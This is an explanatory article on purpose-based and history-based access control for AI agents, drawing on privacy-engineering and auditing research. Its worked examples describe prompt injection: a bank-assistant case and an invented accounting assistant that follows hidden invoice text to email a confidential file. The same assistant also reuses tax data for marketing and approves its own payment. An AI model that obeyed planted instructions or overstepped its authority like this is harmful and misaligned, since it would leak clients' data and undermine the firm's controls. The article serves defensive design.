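# Purpose-based and history-based access control for AI agents

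## What access control decides, and what changes when the requester is an AI agent

Access control determines whether a request to use a protected resource goes ahead. Most systems base the decision on who is asking, which operation they want to perform, and on which resource. Purpose-based access control also considers the reason for the request, so a clerk may open a customer's address to send a bill but not to send an advertisement. History-based access control considers what the requester has already done, so a consultant who has read one bank's confidential plans can no longer open a rival's. Both kinds of rule are decades old and were designed for people and conventional programs. They matter again because companies now connect files, mailboxes and payment systems to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing and making their own requests to outside software.

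### The basic decision

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) represents the access decision as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a domain, which is a context in which a running program holds certain powers. Each column is an object, which can be anything that needs protection, and each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. *Access Control* (Sandhu and Samarati) extends the table from files to bank accounts, where the rights are to inquire, credit and debit. Someone who may debit an account still cannot write to the stored balance, because only the program behind the debit operation can do that. An AI agent's tools are often business operations of this kind, such as approving a payment, which hide the reading and writing of data.

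A full matrix for a large company would be enormous and mostly empty, so administrators use shorter descriptions. In role-based access control, they assign permissions to job roles and people to those roles. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *Role Based Access Control*. In a hospital example from Rutgers University lecture notes, nurses can read charts and update vital signs, while billing clerks can open billing data and submit invoices.

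Roles are poorly suited to decisions that depend on context. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a decision that depends on where a person is and whether that person has had recent training in medical privacy. Administrators can express this with roles only by creating a new one for each combination, so the number of roles grows rapidly. Attribute-based access control instead compares attributes of the requester, the object and the surroundings (time of day, location, threat level) with a written policy, and treats a role as one of the requester's attributes. A typical rule lets people open a document when it belongs to their own department and is no more confidential than their clearance allows.

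Security engineers hold every access control scheme to two old principles. Least privilege means that a program or person gets only the permissions the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every protected operation every time. Hu and colleagues also separate the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. The separation matters in practice because a correct decision doesn't protect a file if a program can reach it by a route that bypasses enforcement.

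### Users, principals and subjects

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, distinguishes users, principals and subjects. A user is a human being. A principal is an identity under which a user acts. For example, Jane Doe, who works on projects Red and Blue, can log in as JDoe.Red, with access to Red's files but not Blue's, as JDoe.Blue, or as JDoe for her personal files. A subject is a running process that acts for one principal. When Jane logs in as JDoe.Red and opens a text editor, the editor is a subject with all of JDoe.Red's rights. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the principal the unit of accountability because the system grants permissions to principals.

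The distinction between user and subject matters because a subject can do harm while its user is innocent. Sandhu's example is the Trojan horse, a program whose hidden code copies secrets using the rights of whoever runs it. Sandhu argues that a computer can't stop a dishonest consultant from leaking a secret by telephone, but it can restrict the programs that run on behalf of an honest consultant.

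An AI agent fits into this scheme as a subject. Each running instance acts for a principal, which in turn represents a person. Hu and colleagues also apply "subject" to humans, but Sandhu's narrower sense suits agents better because it allows an agent to have fewer rights than the person it works for.

### Agents, tool calls and the monitor

A developer gives a language model tools by listing each tool's name, description and arguments in the text the model receives. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and fills in its arguments. Software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces another request or a final answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts any request that makes outside software read, write,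 send or run something as a tool call, even a read that looks harmless. It cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

An AI agent needs a monitor, a component outside the model that checks each tool call against policy before the call runs. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a call as only a proposal. Safety training lowers the rate of unauthorised proposals, and they accept it as a useful first filter. But a trained model's compliance is only probabilistic, and it leaves no record of a policy decision that anyone could inspect later.

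A monitor placed beside the model can use the task and the earlier steps in its decision, but it fails if another code path reaches the tool directly. A monitor inside the email or payment service is much harder to bypass, but the service often receives only a credential that doesn't identify the person or task behind the call. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers.

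### Plans made at run time, and text without authority

Conventional software also acts for principals and calls other services, but its programmers fixed the possible sequences of calls in advance, so an administrator could in principle read the code and grant the permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent attempts to do the equivalent for agents and sort them into four families: writing or deriving policies, establishing identity and delegation, enforcing rules on actions and resources, and controlling where information flows after the agent has read it. They attribute much of the difficulty to the way an agent assembles its plan while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has found.

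One consequence is that a task no longer has a fixed list of permissions. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can fetch a wider dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, and a careful administrator who looked only at that plan would grant them all, though the task never required them. They write the better approach as a condition. Let $G$ be the permissions already granted, $\Pi_q(g)$ the plans that reach goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, and $A(\pi)$ the permissions that plan $\pi$ needs. The system should look for

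$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

and go back to the user for more authority only if the search finds nothing. This is easier to state than to apply, since an agent may have to look at some data before it can tell what each plan would need. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first.

A monitor also needs to know where each piece of text came from and which decisions that source may influence, because the words alone don't reveal either. Suppose the user has allowed the report to go to the partner firm's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a retrieved document says to copy Bob as well. Both pieces of text are relevant to the task and enter the model's input in the same form. The agent can use the directory to identify the recipient the user already allowed, but copying Bob would widen the permission, and nobody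 gave the document the authority to do that.

Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent follows such text as if it were an instruction. An early post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a hypothetical attack on a bank's chat assistant. The attacker sends a customer a transaction request and hides an instruction in the reference field to send the customer's money to the attacker. When the customer asks whether their spending is up this month, the model goes through the transactions and reads the hidden instruction.

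NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* distinguishes prompt injection from SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. Engineers largely solved SQL injection by making the database treat the field strictly as data. According to the NCSC paper, a language model has no built-in division between data and instructions, and existing defences try to add one. The paper calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider manipulates into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reports that the centre warned that full mitigation may never come and urged organisations to focus on limiting the damage. That is a strong argument for a monitor outside the model. Prompt injection is also an easier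 version of Sandhu's Trojan horse, since the attacker only has to write a sentence where the agent will read it, rather than get malicious code onto the machine.

### An accounting firm's assistant

In this example, the staff of an invented accounting firm share one AI assistant. The firm's clients include two rival banks, Northbank and Southbank, and a bakery chain called Miller's. The assistant has four tools, and the firm has written one standing rule for each.

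| Tool | What it does | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read client file | Returns a document from a client's folder | Any client with a current contract |
| Send email | Sends a message, with attachments | Any address, since clients and tax offices are all outside the firm |
| Draft payment | Prepares a transfer from a client's account | Up to £10,000 |
| Approve payment | Releases a transfer that someone has drafted | Up to £10,000 |

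Ana, an accountant, logs in and asks for a draft of Miller's tax return. This starts an assistant instance, which is a subject acting for Ana's principal. The assistant requests Miller's payroll file, and the monitor allows the request because the action is a read and Miller's has a current contract. All four rules are stateless, meaning they depend only on the current request. Each is sensible, and together they permit the following.

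Later in the same session, Ana asks which clients might buy the firm's new pension service. The assistant opens Miller's payroll file again, works out from the ages and salaries that the bakery is a good prospect, and emails its owner an offer. The firm received this data for tax work, but the assistant has used it for marketing. The two reads of the file have the same subject, action and object, so a rule that considers only those three facts cannot allow one and refuse the other. Purpose-based control labels data with the uses it may serve and compares each request's purpose with the label. Data protection law has a related principle, purpose limitation, which forbids using personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes stated at collection.

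Northbank then wants advice on how much to set aside for bad loans. The assistant reads Northbank's forecasts and, for comparison, Southbank's. Both banks have contracts, so both reads are allowed, and Northbank gets advice based on a competitor's confidential forecasts. Reading either file alone would have been fine. The Chinese Wall model, which came out of financial consulting, lets a subject choose freely at first, then blocks access to competitors of any company whose files the subject has read. After reading Northbank's files, the subject may still open the bakery's, but not another bank's.

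The payment tools fail in a different way. The assistant has both tools because junior staff use it to draft payments and managers use it to approve them. Suppose it drafts a £9,400 transfer to a supplier, then finds the unapproved payment in the queue and approves it. Firms normally split these steps between two people so that no one person can move money by mistake or fraud. Taking away the approval tool would restore the split, but managers could no longer use it. A separation-of-duty rule is narrower because it leaves both tools in place and only stops whoever drafted a payment from approving that same payment.

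The failures so far require no attacker, only ordinary requests and an agent that looks for the shortest way to finish them. In the last failure, an attacker sends the firm an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch Northbank's credit file and email it to a given address. The assistant reads the invoice, reads the file, and sends it. Surapani and colleagues use the same pair of steps, a sensitive read followed by an email, as an example in which neither step is forbidden on its own. This weakness is much older than agents. Sandhu and Samarati point out that ordinary user-granted permissions don't limit what a reader does with information afterwards.

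A crude fix would be to block all email once the assistant has opened a confidential file. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop Ana from sending Miller's its own tax return. Blocking a legitimate action is called a false denial, and a firm that has many of them will switch the monitor off. A better rule has to use the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results, to check whose file the assistant read and whether the recipient is entitled to it. A rule that uses the trace is called a history rule, and the stretch of activity whose trace it can use is called a session.

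Attribute-based control could in principle handle all four cases. Its definition puts no limit on the attributes, so a policy could compare "purpose of this request" or "banks already read" like any other value. But Surapani and colleagues warn that where the surrounding software cannot reliably supply a request's purpose or the sensitivity of the data, the decision either refuses too much or rests on attributes that the governed model itself produced. If the assistant fills in "tax work" on its own request for the payroll file, the monitor's decision depends on a label from the system it is meant to check. The trace is more trustworthy, because the monitor can record calls as they pass. According to the same review, however, the access services of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can restrict which categories of tool an agent may call, but cannot tie a call to the task that justifies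 it or judge it against earlier reads and writes.

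## Purpose labels on data: the model from privacy engineering

The accounting firm's assistant used Miller's payroll file to sell pensions, a reuse of personal data that purpose limitation restricts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Under two related principles, they may hold no more personal data than those purposes require and may keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. They must also be able to demonstrate that they comply.

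The regulation bars only later uses that are "incompatible" with the stated purposes, so it allows some reuse. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, described the principle as a balance between predictability and the practical need for flexibility. To judge a new use, the Working Party looked at how the new purpose relates to the old one, what people would reasonably expect given the context of collection, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect them, and which safeguards the organisation has put in place. A program can't make this judgement from the contents of a database, so a person has to make it first, and software can then enforce the result.

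The GDPR establishes in advance that further processing for scientific research, statistics or public-interest archiving is not incompatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. A pending EU reform, the Digital Omnibus, would declare such processing compatible regardless of the ordinary compatibility conditions, according to the proposed wording in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal also broadens "scientific research" so far that commercial AI development might qualify. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), which opened talks with the European Parliament but did not change the law. In a system that labels data with purposes, the dispute would be about how much the "research" label covers.

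Rules about who may do what are poorly suited to promises of this kind. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) quotes a typical privacy policy, in which a company promises to use customer information for billing and for resolving problems with its service. The policy names no employee and no operation, so it can't be written as an entry in an access matrix. A company could give billing clerks one role and marketers another, but this fails when one person does both jobs. Customers may also have agreed to different uses, even if their records are identical.

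### From published promises to enforcement

Early work focused on writing the promises down. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, let websites publish in machine-readable form what data they collected, for which purposes, who would receive it and how long they would keep it. A browser could compare a site's policy with its user's preferences, but P3P had no mechanism to make the site's own systems follow the policy.

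IBM designed the Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL) for use inside a company. An EPAL rule allows or denies an action by a category of user on a category of data for a given purpose. It can also include conditions, as well as obligations that the surrounding system must carry out. Byun and colleagues point out that EPAL didn't link its categories of data to the tables where a company stores the data.

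*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that the database itself should enforce privacy promises. In its example, Alice and Bob are customers of an online bookseller called Mississippi. Alice agrees to the use of her data only for her purchase, while Bob also agrees to its use for book recommendations. Their records are labeled with these purposes, and every query is labeled with its own purpose.

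Mallory, a possibly dishonest employee in Mississippi's customer service department, tags a query "purchase" and asks for credit card details. The database refuses to run it because only the charging application may read card details for that purpose. A query tagged "recommendations" does run, but it returns Bob's books and not Alice's. Mallory then tries to take the email addresses of all registered customers. Customer service reads email addresses every day to answer questions about orders, so neither check stops him. Purpose is the central concept of this early design, but the design also needs the requester's history to catch such a query. It therefore adds a check on the results, which compares the query with past queries by the same user for the same purpose. If customer service normally looks at fewer than 1,000 records a day, and only at unfulfilled orders, Mallory's query stands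 out.

Agrawal and colleagues presented their architecture as a sketch and pointed out a weakness in it. Suppose Bob accepts telemarketing calls on his home number but gave the shop his business number only so it could contact him. If the database stores one set of purposes for Bob as a whole, a telemarketing query will return both numbers. They suggested splitting the telemarketing purpose into "telemarketing-home" and "telemarketing-business". Byun and colleagues instead attached purposes to smaller pieces of data, and also arranged the purposes in a hierarchy.

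### The purpose tree and the compliance test

In the model of Byun and colleagues, a company first draws up a tree of purposes, with the most general at the top and more specific ones below. In their example of a retailer, the prefixes D and T mark direct and third-party marketing.

```
General-Purpose
├── Admin
│   ├── Profiling
│   └── Analysis
├── Purchase
├── Shipping
└── Marketing
    ├── Direct
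    │   ├── D-Email
    │   │   ├── Special-Offers
    │   │   └── Service-Updates
    │   ├── D-Phone
    │   └── D-Postal
    └── Third-Party
        ├── T-Email
        └── T-Postal
```

They considered letting a purpose have two parents, which would allow a single "Email" entry, but rejected the idea for the time being because "Email" alone wouldn't show whose email it was. The tree also happens to fit the advice of European regulators, who told companies to avoid bare descriptions such as "marketing" and to break general purposes into sub-purposes, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle* (2013).

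Each piece of data then gets an intended purpose, made up of two sets of entries from the tree. $AIP$ holds the allowed intended purposes and $PIP$ the prohibited ones. The system expands both sets before using them. Write $\mathrm{Desc}(x)$ for $x$ and everything below it in the tree, and $\mathrm{Anc}(x)$ for $x$ and everything above it. Then

$$AIP^{*} = \bigcup_{a \in AIP} \mathrm{Desc}(a), \qquad PIP^{*} = \bigcup_{p \in PIP} \bigl(\mathrm{Desc}(p) \cup \mathrm{Anc}(p)\bigr).$$

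Permission spreads only downwards, while prohibition spreads both ways. A request comes with an access purpose $ap$, which is a single entry in the tree, and it complies when

$$ap \in AIP^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad ap \notin PIP^{*}.$$

A purpose that nobody mentioned fails the first condition, so access is refused by default. A purpose in both expanded sets fails the second, so a prohibition always overrides a permission.

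Byun and colleagues give the example of a label that allows Admin and Direct and prohibits D-Email. The allowed set expands to Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct and all five purposes under Direct. The prohibited set expands down to Special-Offers and Service-Updates, and up to Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose.

| Access purpose | In expanded allowed set | In expanded prohibited set | Decision |
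|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Yes | No | Allow |
| D-Phone | Yes | No | Allow |
| Direct | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Special-Offers | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Marketing | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Shipping | No | No | Refuse |

The system refuses a request made for Direct, even though the label explicitly allows that purpose, because Direct includes email marketing, which the label forbids. If the system granted the request, a marketing team could get an address for direct marketing in general and then use it to send the forbidden emails. The team has to ask for D-Phone or D-Postal instead, and both pass. In effect, listing Direct as allowed permits only the kinds of direct marketing that no prohibition covers.

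Byun and colleagues acknowledge that the prohibited set adds no expressive power. They could have written the same label as a longer list of allowed purposes: Admin and its two sub-purposes, plus D-Phone and D-Postal. They keep the prohibited set because some policies are naturally stated as prohibitions, the labels are shorter, and a company that must obey a law wants a guarantee that no permission can override. In one of their examples, the company uses data about children under 13 only to provide the services the children request. The label allows General-Purpose and prohibits Admin and Marketing, which leaves Purchase and Shipping.

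The two ways of writing a label are equivalent only while the tree stays the same. If the retailer later adds "Model-Training" directly under General-Purpose, the children's label will allow it once the system recomputes the expansions, but an explicit list of Purchase and Shipping would not. Broad permissions with exceptions are riskier because the GDPR requires organisations to specify purposes when they collect the data.

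### Labels on tables, columns, rows and cells

A database can attach these labels at four levels. A label on a whole table suits data such as a web server's access log, where every entry falls under the same policy. A label on a column suits data whose use the company fixes for everyone, such as the card details in an order. A label on a row suits a customer's postal address, because people normally allow or forbid use of the whole address rather than the street and city separately. A label on a single cell, the finest level, directly solves the problem of Bob's two telephone numbers.

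The system that Byun and colleagues describe enforces purpose labels by rewriting each query before the database runs it. They add a clause to the query language SQL that states the purpose, so a marketer asks for names and phone numbers from the customer table "for Marketing". If the relevant labels are on the table or its columns, the system compares them with the purpose once and rejects the whole query if any check fails. If the labels are on rows or cells, the system adds conditions to the query so that the database checks each label while running it. The result then omits the whole record of a customer who allows marketing use of her name but not her phone number. Byun and colleagues note that a system could instead leave the forbidden value blank where incomplete records are acceptable.

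The rewriting has to cover the data a query tests as well as the data it returns. For example, a query made for third-party marketing might ask for the names of customers who earn more than 100,000, when the policy allows that use of names but not of incomes. If the system checked only the label on names, the marketer would learn that everyone on the list earns more than 100,000. The system therefore checks the label on income too.

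If a query has no stated purpose, the system treats it as a request for General-Purpose. Because prohibitions spread upwards, a single prohibition anywhere in a label blocks such a query. A label that allows everything and prohibits nothing permits it.

### What the checks cost

Checking a request takes very little computation. The system gives every purpose in the tree its own bit and stores each expanded set as a string of bits. It then tests a request with two bitwise AND operations. The result must be zero against the prohibited string and nonzero against the allowed string.

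Storage depends on how fine the labels are. A label on a table adds one entry to a separate policy table, and labels on columns add one entry per column. Row labels add two columns to the data table, one for each set. Cell labels add two for every existing column. If a row takes $t$ bytes and has $n$ columns, and the tree has $s$ purposes, cell labels increase the size of the table by the fraction

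$$\frac{2n(s/8)}{t}.$$

With seven columns and 14 purposes, this comes to 24.5 bytes per row. That is about 10% of a 250-byte row, but it would almost double the size of a 25-byte row. Byun and colleagues saw the size double on their smallest rows and called this an extreme case, since records about people are usually longer. They also expect companies to need row or cell labels only for the few items that customers have a choice about.

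To measure speed, they ran queries on synthetic tables in an Oracle database, on an ordinary computer of the time with one gigabyte of memory. Going from a tree of five purposes to one of 14 made no substantial difference, and neither did adding prohibitions to permissions. The number of checks mattered more. With row labels, the system makes one check per row, however many columns the query reads, but with cell labels, each extra column adds more checks. Their charts show slowdowns of less than 3.5 times for cell labels on tables of up to a million rows. An index that stores the answers for each purpose in advance removed most of the slowdown.

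These figures are good evidence that the compliance test has acceptable overhead, but they cover only part of a working system. Byun and colleagues had not yet implemented the rewriting algorithm, so they rewrote the test queries by hand. They also set every label to allow every purpose, so the tests never filtered anything out. The measurements also exclude the work of deciding what the labels should contain, customer by customer and law by law.

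### How the system learns the purpose

The compliance test takes the access purpose as given, and the model doesn't define what makes an access "for" shipping rather than something else. Byun and colleagues describe three ways for the system to obtain a purpose, each of which requires trusting something different.

The simplest method is for the user to declare the purpose. They adopted this method in 2004, and they admit that the privacy it provides depends entirely on the user's honesty, since anyone can type "purchase" whatever their real purpose is.

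A company can instead register a purpose for each application or stored procedure (a small program kept inside the database). A procedure that can only print delivery labels reads addresses for shipping, no matter who runs it. The company then trusts the people who examined the program, rather than the user, and assumes that the program does just one job. Byun and colleagues say that this method fails for complex applications that read various data for multiple purposes. An AI agent that writes both tax returns and sales emails is such an application.

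The third method is to infer the purpose from the circumstances. If an employee of the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular application during business hours, Byun and colleagues conclude that the purpose must be shipping. That is a reasonable guess, but the same facts would hold if the employee were looking up a former partner. The method relies on people in a given situation nearly always having the same purpose.

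A follow-up paper, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005), combines the first method with elements of the third. Users still declare a purpose, but the system checks whether they are entitled to claim it. Administrators grant purposes to "conditional roles", which are ordinary job roles with conditions attached. For example, members of the email marketing team may claim the purpose Service-Updates only if they are recorded as handling update notices, and only between 9 am and 5 pm.

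This check catches a shipping clerk who claims to be doing marketing, but not someone who is entitled to two purposes and declares the wrong one. Miller's accountant Ana, for example, may well have good reason to do both tax work and marketing, so the system would accept either purpose from her. The check limits which false claims a person can make and records what they claimed, but it can't establish that the claim was true.

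### Later refinements

The 2005 paper also extends the labels to data arranged in nested documents, where labelling every part by hand would be tedious and wasteful. The parts of a document inherit its label, and each document inherits the label of its type. These labels can conflict. For example, the type might allow Marketing and prohibit Admin, while a particular document does the reverse. Byun and colleagues therefore distinguish strong labels, which more specific labels cannot override, from weak ones, which they can. A company could use a strong label for a legal prohibition and a weak one for a default that customers may change.

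Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, add conditional purposes to the allowed and prohibited ones. For example, a customer might allow analysis of her purchases on condition that her name is removed first. If she could only allow or prohibit the analysis, a cautious customer would have to prohibit it. Kabir and colleagues argue that the extra category lets companies obtain more information from people while still protecting their privacy. It also brings the labels closer to data protection law, where permission for a new use often depends on safeguards. However, the system must now evaluate conditions as well as look up purposes, and it can't do so reliably if the information it uses is inaccurate.

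### After the data leaves the database

None of these versions controls what happens to an answer after the database returns it. Byun and colleagues state in 2004 that they are "not concerned with information flow issues". They contrast their model with the multilevel databases used for classified material, which restrict how information moves between security levels.

Because of this omission, the accounting firm's assistant could use Miller's payroll file for marketing even if the firm labels the file for tax work only and the assistant always declares its purpose honestly. The assistant reads the file to draft the tax return, and the database correctly allows this. When Ana asks who might buy a pension, the database would refuse a second read for marketing. But the ages and salaries are still in the model's input from the first read, so the assistant can write the offer without querying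 the database again.

One possible remedy, which Byun and colleagues list as future work, is the "sticky policy", under which the rules that applied when a company collected data continue to govern it wherever it goes. They call this a challenging problem and a vital element of privacy protection. Byun's doctoral thesis, *Toward privacy-preserving database management systems*, pairs purpose-based control with anonymisation, which protects people by changing the data itself and so still works where nobody can control access. Anonymisation could serve a researcher who needs only totals and averages, but it does not help with Miller's tax return, which has to contain real salaries.

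## When an action counts as being for a purpose

A purpose label protects data only if someone can tell what each access is for. The labelling systems rely for this on the user's word, on whoever registers an application, or on a guess from the circumstances. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, a 2013 thesis, describes the purposes in most of the privacy literature as opaque labels with little or no meaning. Tschantz, Datta and Wing proposed in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. By this definition, an email sent as part of a marketing plan is for marketing even if it sells nothing.

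Privacy policies contain two kinds of purpose rule. An only-for rule allows only the purposes it lists, as when Bank of America let employees access customer information for business purposes only. A not-for rule forbids one purpose, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of people's emails for marketing. To enforce either rule, an auditor has to decide whether an action was for the named purpose. If it was, the action complies with an only-for rule but violates a not-for rule.

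### The physician's X-ray

In Tschantz and colleagues' main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that uses a new technique to find bone damage in X-ray images. He X-rays a patient and sends the patient's record to his practice. US medical privacy law allows this for treatment. The physician says he sent the record to get a diagnosis, but the hospital's auditor suspects he did it for the fee.

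If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, he can't have done so for treatment, because the practice can only work with X-rays. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, the referral added nothing. If the X-ray was unclear and the test had a chance of explaining it, the referral was for treatment, even if the test then failed. It was also for treatment if he could have made the diagnosis himself but a second opinion would have improved it.

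An action can be for a purpose even if the purpose could be achieved without it. Suppose a physician can resolve an unclear X-ray either by sending it to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan. Neither is necessary, since the other would do, so if only necessary actions counted, whichever he chose would not be for diagnosis.

Tschantz and colleagues use a weaker test, non-redundancy, which they take from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation. The auditor deletes one action from the sequence the physician carried out and leaves the rest unchanged. If the sequence still leads to a diagnosis, the deleted action was redundant. If he chose the specialist, deleting the referral leaves no diagnosis, so the referral passes. If he did both and either would have been enough, the test oddly counts both as redundant, because deleting either one alone still leaves a diagnosis. The formal model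 below avoids this by considering actions in order, so that only the second is wasted.

To test whether people share this idea of purpose, the researchers surveyed online workers and analysed 187 responses. Participants read that a hospital may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient. They then read about a case worker who shared a record as part of a plan whose sole goal was either to treat the patient or to save the hospital money. When the goal was treatment, 97% said the case worker had obeyed the rule if the treatment succeeded, and 95% said so if it failed. When the goal was to save money, the figures were 24% and 17%.

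These results are strong evidence that most people judge an action's purpose by the plan behind it rather than by its outcome, at least when they know the plan. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that describing the plans to participants may have led them to think in terms of plans. An auditor usually has no such description and has to infer the plan from the actions.

### Purpose as optimal planning

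To do this, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, such as "unclear X-ray", a set of actions, the probability $t(s,a)(s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The reward measures how well an action serves one purpose, so treatment and profit have different reward functions over the same states. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

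A strategy $\sigma$ chooses an action for every state. Its value from state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

$$V(\sigma,s) = r(s,\sigma(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s,\sigma(s))(s')\,V(\sigma,s').$$

A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value from any state. The model assumes that someone who cares only about the given purpose will follow an optimal strategy.

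In the physician's case, an X-ray is clear with probability 0.9 and unclear otherwise. A diagnosis is worth 12, and every other action is worth nothing in itself. If the X-ray is unclear, his practice's test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9. After a clear X-ray, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, but sending the record first delays the diagnosis and reduces its value to 10.8. After an unclear X-ray, stopping is worth nothing and sending the record is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 12 = 8.64$. A physician who plans only for treatment will therefore send the record only when the X-ray is unclear.

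Discounting rules out wasted actions that delay a reward, but not those that come after the last reward. A physician who sends the record after making the diagnosis loses no reward by doing so. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which has no reward and ends all activity. They discard any optimal strategy if another optimal strategy does the same things but sometimes stops sooner and never stops later. They prove that at least one optimal strategy always remains.

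The formal test is stricter than the informal one. If the MRI scan would give a slightly better diagnosis than the specialist, sending the record to the specialist is no longer optimal, so under the formal test it does not count as being for treatment. Yet a physician who made this second-best choice may have been trying to treat the patient.

### What a log can prove

The AUDIT algorithm takes a model for one purpose and a log of states and actions. It checks that the log is possible under the model, then calculates $V^{*}(s)$, the best value achievable from each state, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$, the value of taking the logged action and acting optimally afterwards. The log fails if any action has $Q^{*}(s,a) < V^{*}(s)$, because a better choice was available. It also fails if $Q^{*}(s,a) \le 0$ for any action other than Stop, because the person could have stopped instead.

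A failure means that no optimal plan for the purpose could have produced the log. The results below assume that the model is right and the person plans perfectly.

| Rule | No plan for the named purpose fits | Some plan for it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | The physician broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | The physician obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

If the log records a clear X-ray followed by a referral, the physician has broken the only-for rule. If the X-ray was unclear, the log is consistent with a treatment plan but doesn't prove he had one. For example, if each referral earns him a profit of 9, sending the record after an unclear X-ray both helps his patient and makes him money.

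Tschantz and colleagues go further and say that the physician's whole treatment strategy is also optimal for profit. With their numbers it isn't, because a physician who wanted money would also refer patients with clear X-rays. Nine out of ten X-rays in the example are clear, so a longer log would probably expose a physician who was after profit, unless he referred only patients with unclear X-rays.

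They consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an only-for rule in realistic cases, but they think this matters little because a person who passes an audit has at least behaved as the rule requires. For a not-for rule, they advise auditors to investigate only logs that fit a plan for the forbidden purpose and no plan for a permitted one. Tschantz, Datta and Wing had also argued, in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that rules against conflicts of interest and rules that separate duties are justified because people can deny their motives. A hospital could forbid physicians from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion, without having to find out why a physician made a referral.

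The algorithm takes a lot of computation. The researchers tested it on a model of when a physician may read records in a regional database. When the model included the physician's last two actions, it had 1,088 states, and one audit took 1.3 to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three actions, it had 16,250 states, and an audit took 4 to 70 minutes.

A monitor could not wait that long before each tool call, but an organisation can run the algorithm in advance and turn the results into a simple rule. In one case, a physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a given patient. Reading that patient's record was justified only if it would improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as general medical study. The database's managers could therefore reasonably forbid physicians from reading the records of patients they have no reason to expect to see.

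### Reading information and using it

The 2012 model covers visible actions, such as sending a record, but not what the accounting firm's assistant does with Miller's salaries after reading them for the tax return. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended the model to the use of information. In the paper's example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but its database returns gender along with other details. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, a second scores 3 with women and 9 with men, and a third scores 7 with everyone.

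A network that uses gender can always score 9. If it ignores gender and expects equal numbers of men and women, the first two advertisements are worth 6 on average, so it shows everyone the third. The auditor solves the model as though the planner could not tell men from women, then checks whether the network showed the advertisements in that solution. Similarly, an auditor could ask whether an assistant that ignored Miller's salaries would have had any reason to offer the bakery a pension.

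The researchers distinguish two standards of compliance. The cognitive standard requires the network to have planned without the information, while the behaviourist standard only requires its actions to match what such a planner might have done. A log can never establish compliance with the cognitive standard, since the network might have chosen the same advertisement because it paid the largest kickback.

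### Several purposes at once

People often act for more than one purpose, and the planning account handles this well only when they consider the purposes one after another. The 2011 report imagines that Yahoo, which had promised not to contact children for marketing, gives its games site a name that is easier to market. Yahoo then tells all the site's users, including children, to update their bookmarks. It chooses the new name for marketing but sends the notice so that existing users can still find the site. Tschantz and colleagues assign each action to the purpose the planner was pursuing when choosing it, so the notice does not break the promise.

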